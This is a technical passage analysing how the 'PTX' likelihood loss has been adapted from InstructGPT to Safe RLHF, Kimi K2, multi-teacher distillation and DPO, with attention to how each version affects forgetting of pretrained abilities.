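Low forgetting in these models is also weak evidence that developers can omit pretraining text, because Harmon and colleagues measured the results of finished training recipes, which may already include protection against forgetting. Many of the tested models belong to the Qwen family, and Alibaba used the pretraining term for the first generation of Qwen in 2023. Finding out whether the term is still needed would require training a current model with and without it while keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

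## Replacing pretraining text with curated examples

A developer who fine-tunes another company's model usually can't use PPO-ptx as OpenAI did, because companies rarely publish their pretraining text. Some teams have kept the loss but use it to raise the likelihood of instruction-and-answer pairs or other selected examples instead, and they often still call it a "PTX loss". This version protects different abilities than OpenAI's does, and the teams that use it have published very little evidence that it helps.

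### The same loss on answers

In Equation 2, OpenAI's term is γ times the average of log π(*x*), where *x* is a stretch of GPT-3's training text. Dai and colleagues, who had no access to their model's pretraining data, used

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

where *x* is an instruction and *y* is its answer in a supervised fine-tuning dataset. (They print the formula without the logarithm, which must be a slip. The gradient of an answer's raw probability is the gradient of its log probability times the probability itself. For a 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, that factor is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the term would do nothing.)

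The log probability of a whole pair splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(x, y) = \log \pi(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The altered term trains the policy to predict the response but not the instruction. If an instruction contains a French paragraph to translate, the term trains the policy to produce the English version but not to predict the French. OpenAI's term would train it on both.

The term also now pulls the policy toward the behavior of a fine-tuned assistant, whereas OpenAI's version pulls it toward GPT-3's knowledge of ordinary text. Raising the likelihood still reduces a forward KL divergence, but the divergence runs from the dataset's answers to the policy's, so the policy does best by answering each instruction as the dataset does. Going by the formulas alone, one would expect the two versions to differ roughly as follows.

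| Ability | Practice from pretraining text | Practice from instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary prose | A lot | Almost none |
| Translation | Some, where the corpus has bilingual text | Only if the dataset has translation tasks |
| Reading long passages | A lot | Only if the instructions include passages |
| Following instructions | Little | A lot |
| Length and format of answers | Little | A lot |

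The altered term might still improve on the original in some ways. On zero-shot DROP, where OpenAI's pretraining text recovered little of the lost performance, a few thousand reading questions with short answers such as "25 to 44" might have recovered more. Curated answers can also leave out the misconceptions found in web text, which may partly explain why PPO-ptx reduced truthfulness. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on InstructGPT.

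The drawback of curated examples is their limited coverage. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* models a policy as a mixture of an old and a new behavior. Supervised training on new examples alone shrinks the old behavior's share toward zero. If a fraction λ of the training examples shows the old behavior, the best policy keeps it at a share of exactly λ, so 10% old data preserves a 10% share. The theory covers only two behaviors, but its logic suggests that a third, absent from both sets of examples, would get no protection. A developer who replays 52,000 chatbot answers is therefore choosing, perhaps unintentionally, to preserve chatbot answering over other old behaviors.

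In a real network, abilities share parameters, so training one can improve another. For example, training a model to summarize articles also gives it some practice at reading. But this benefit is indirect and hard to predict, whereas a random sample of pretraining text includes a little of almost everything the model learned.

The source of the curated answers probably also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, and it learned the new task without forgetting old ones as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning directly. They conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, and that the training algorithm matters only because it affects that distribution. If so, answers close to what the policy would already write are fairly safe to train on, but answers in a very different style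 could cause some of the drift that the term is meant to prevent.

### Safe RLHF and its successor

Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. One model scores helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores harmfulness. A multiplier λ (unrelated to the fraction above) rises while average harmfulness is above the limit and falls while it is below. The policy update weights helpfulness by 1/(1+λ) and harmlessness by λ/(1+λ), so at λ = 3, helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight and harmlessness gets three quarters.

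Dai and colleagues leave the PTX gradient out of this division and multiply it only by γ, so the curated answers keep the same nominal weight no matter how the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness shifts.

The PTX term may matter more in Safe RLHF than in a single run of PPO, because Safe RLHF repeats the whole procedure three times and changes the KL penalty's reference model each time. In the first round, the penalty keeps the policy near Alpaca-7B, the model that training started from. In the second, it keeps the policy near the result of the first round. The policy could therefore move far from Alpaca-7B over three rounds while the penalty stays modest in each. The PTX term uses the same Alpaca dataset in every round, so it is the only part of the objective still tied to the starting point. Dai and colleagues nevertheless cut its coefficient from 8 to 2 and then to 1, which weakened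 that tie as the KL penalty's reference model changed.

Safe RLHF doesn't explain those values, and it gives no reason for including the PTX term beyond following InstructGPT's procedure. Using Alpaca is defensible, since Marek and colleagues found that next-token training on another model's pretraining data can do more harm than good. But the Safe RLHF experiments don't show whether the PTX term preserved anything. They test whether the method makes answers more helpful and less harmful, and the ablation examines the design of the cost model.

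The successor to Safe RLHF that has the most similar name is a method from another group. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

Here *J_R* is average helpfulness and *J_C* is the amount by which average harmfulness exceeds the limit. The penalty is zero below the limit. They also trained the cost model on absolute "safe" and "unsafe" labels, because a model trained on comparisons can give a harmless answer a bad score just because it was paired with an even safer one.

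This method's main objective has no PTX term. Pandit and colleagues add a KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting. Their description of the original Safe RLHF also mentions its KL penalty but omits its PTX loss. Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence for the new cost model and penalty, but it has no bearing on the likelihood of curated answers.

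### Kimi K2's hand-selected samples

The most prominent recent use of the name is in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, including math, logic puzzles, programming, safety and creative writing. Moonshot added an "auxiliary PTX loss" on a dataset of "hand-selected, high-quality samples".

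Moonshot says it wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data during joint training on all these tasks, and to reduce the risk of overfitting to the limited set of tasks it was trained on. The second reason is close to OpenAI's, since even a much wider set of tasks than InstructGPT's will leave some out.

The data are very different, though. OpenAI sampled its text at random, and the amount was about 1.4% of what GPT-3 had trained on. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.4% of that would be 210 billion, too many to select by hand. Moonshot's set must therefore be a tiny and deliberately unrepresentative sample. The description of the loss doesn't specify whether the samples are documents or answers to prompts, so it's unclear which of the two formulas applies.

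If the set has only a few thousand samples, the policy can also raise their likelihood by memorizing them. A memorized sample produces almost no gradient, so it stops affecting the policy even if the abilities it was meant to represent have declined. OpenAI's two million texts were much harder to memorize in a single run. Whether Kimi K2 memorized its samples would depend on the size of the set and the number of passes through it.

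The rest of Kimi K2's objective suggests why Moonshot wanted a fixed anchor. For each problem, the policy from the previous iteration, π_old, writes several answers, and training minimizes the average of

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where *r̄* is the average reward of those answers and τ is a constant that limits the size of the change. An answer's contribution is zero when the logarithm equals (*r* − *r̄*)/τ. With an invented τ of 1 and a reward 0.5 above average, the answer should become e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely. Then the new policy becomes π_old and the count starts again. If the same gap persisted for five iterations, the answer would end up about 12 times as likely as at the start, and at no point would the formula register more than one iteration's worth of drift. OpenAI's KL penalty used the same SFT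 model throughout its run. In the objective that Moonshot describes, only the PTX loss refers to something that stays put.

Moonshot writes that the PTX loss "substantially improves the model's generalization across a broader range of domains". It gives no coefficient with this claim, no scores with and without the loss, and no list of the domains that improved. The benchmark results don't isolate the loss's effect either, because they compare the finished Kimi K2 with other companies' models. They include DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT lost points, but a good score there could come from the PTX loss, from a separate reward for making only claims that a supplied text supports, or from pretraining.

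In Safe RLHF and Kimi K2, "PTX" refers to a likelihood loss that runs alongside reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested training on a random sample of the original corpus, which refreshes whatever the model learned from that corpus. Safe RLHF doesn't do this, and apparently Kimi K2 doesn't either, so OpenAI's evidence for that mechanism shouldn't count as evidence for these versions.

### What newer models do instead

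It is unclear whether Moonshot's next model used the PTX loss. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a revised objective that limits how far each token's probability can move and penalizes the squared log-ratio to the previous policy. Its account of reinforcement learning doesn't mention a PTX loss. This is only limited evidence that Moonshot dropped the loss, because the formula printed for Kimi K2 didn't include it either, and Moonshot described it separately as an addition.

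Moonshot's loss addressed the difficulty of training one policy on many kinds of task. By mid-2026, several developers were addressing it differently, by training a separate specialist for each kind of task and then merging the specialists into one model. They merged them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates an answer and the specialist for that domain scores it token by token.

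*IQuest-Q1* (2026), about a model for programming and other computer work, gives a typical formula for the training signal:

$$\tilde a_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)},\, -c,\, c\right)$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability for the token, *p* is the student's, and *c* is a limit on the signal. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. This number takes the place of the advantage in PPO. A PTX loss, by contrast, can only push tokens up, and only tokens that somebody else wrote.

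Forgetting does less harm when each teacher is a specialist. If a programming specialist forgets how to write a story, the student loses little, because it learns only programming from that teacher. But this doesn't protect an ability that has neither a teacher nor prompts. InstructGPT's KL penalty had the same gap with translation, and a broad sample of pretraining text would still cover more abilities.

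The models differ in the details:

- *IQuest-Q1* used four specialists, including one for long programming and cybersecurity tasks, and started the student from a supervised fine-tuned model.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model at the 250-billion-parameter scale that first went through reinforcement learning on many science and math tasks and then learned from twelve specialists. The report leaves out the data for that earlier reinforcement learning, so it can't settle whether curated text was in the mix.
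- *Kimi K3* (2026), on Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, reports reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, a summary of the full report, Moonshot then distilled the resulting policies into one. The summary does contain the letters "PTX", but there they refer to code for graphics processors.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) first tried joint reinforcement learning on several domains and found that it did not easily produce good results in all of them, even though careful balancing was possible in principle. It then merged specialists with a variation on the formula above, in which the signal is the difference in log probability between a specialist and the model it was trained from. If specialist training raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the signal is 0.18, and if training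 left the probability unchanged, the signal is zero. The student therefore learns only what each specialist gained from its training. A KL penalty toward a reference model limits the student's drift.

None of these accounts compares distillation with a PTX loss. They show that distillation now gives developers another way to combine abilities, but not whether adding curated or pretraining text to it would help.

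### The likelihood term in direct preference optimization

A term that looks almost identical has a different job in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

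The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the policy can reduce it while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log probability falls further. Suppose both answers start with a log probability of −20 and β is 0.1. In one outcome, the preferred answer stays at −20 and the rejected one drops to −40. In another, the preferred answer drops to −25 and the rejected one to −45. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 in both cases, but in the second the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both.

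Adding a multiple of −log π(*y_w* | *x*) to the loss separates the two tied outcomes. If the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the code averages the added term over them, a weight of 0.2 makes the loss for the second outcome 0.05 higher than for the first.

Meta gave such a term a weight of 0.2 when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. The term was meant to stabilize training, keep the format of the answers intact and stop preferred answers from losing probability. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a 2024 method by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, applies the same idea to math problems, where the preferred solutions are those that reach the right answer. When they trained models without the term, correct solutions became less likely during training, and the models solved fewer problems than those trained with it.

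That is better evidence than either Safe RLHF or Kimi K2 offers for its PTX loss, but it concerns a different kind of term. The term in DPO acts on the same answers as the preference loss, much as Google's 2016 translation system mixed its reward with the likelihood of human translations. If the preference data contain no French, the term doesn't train the policy on French. A developer worried about losing pretrained skills would still need separate text that exercises them.
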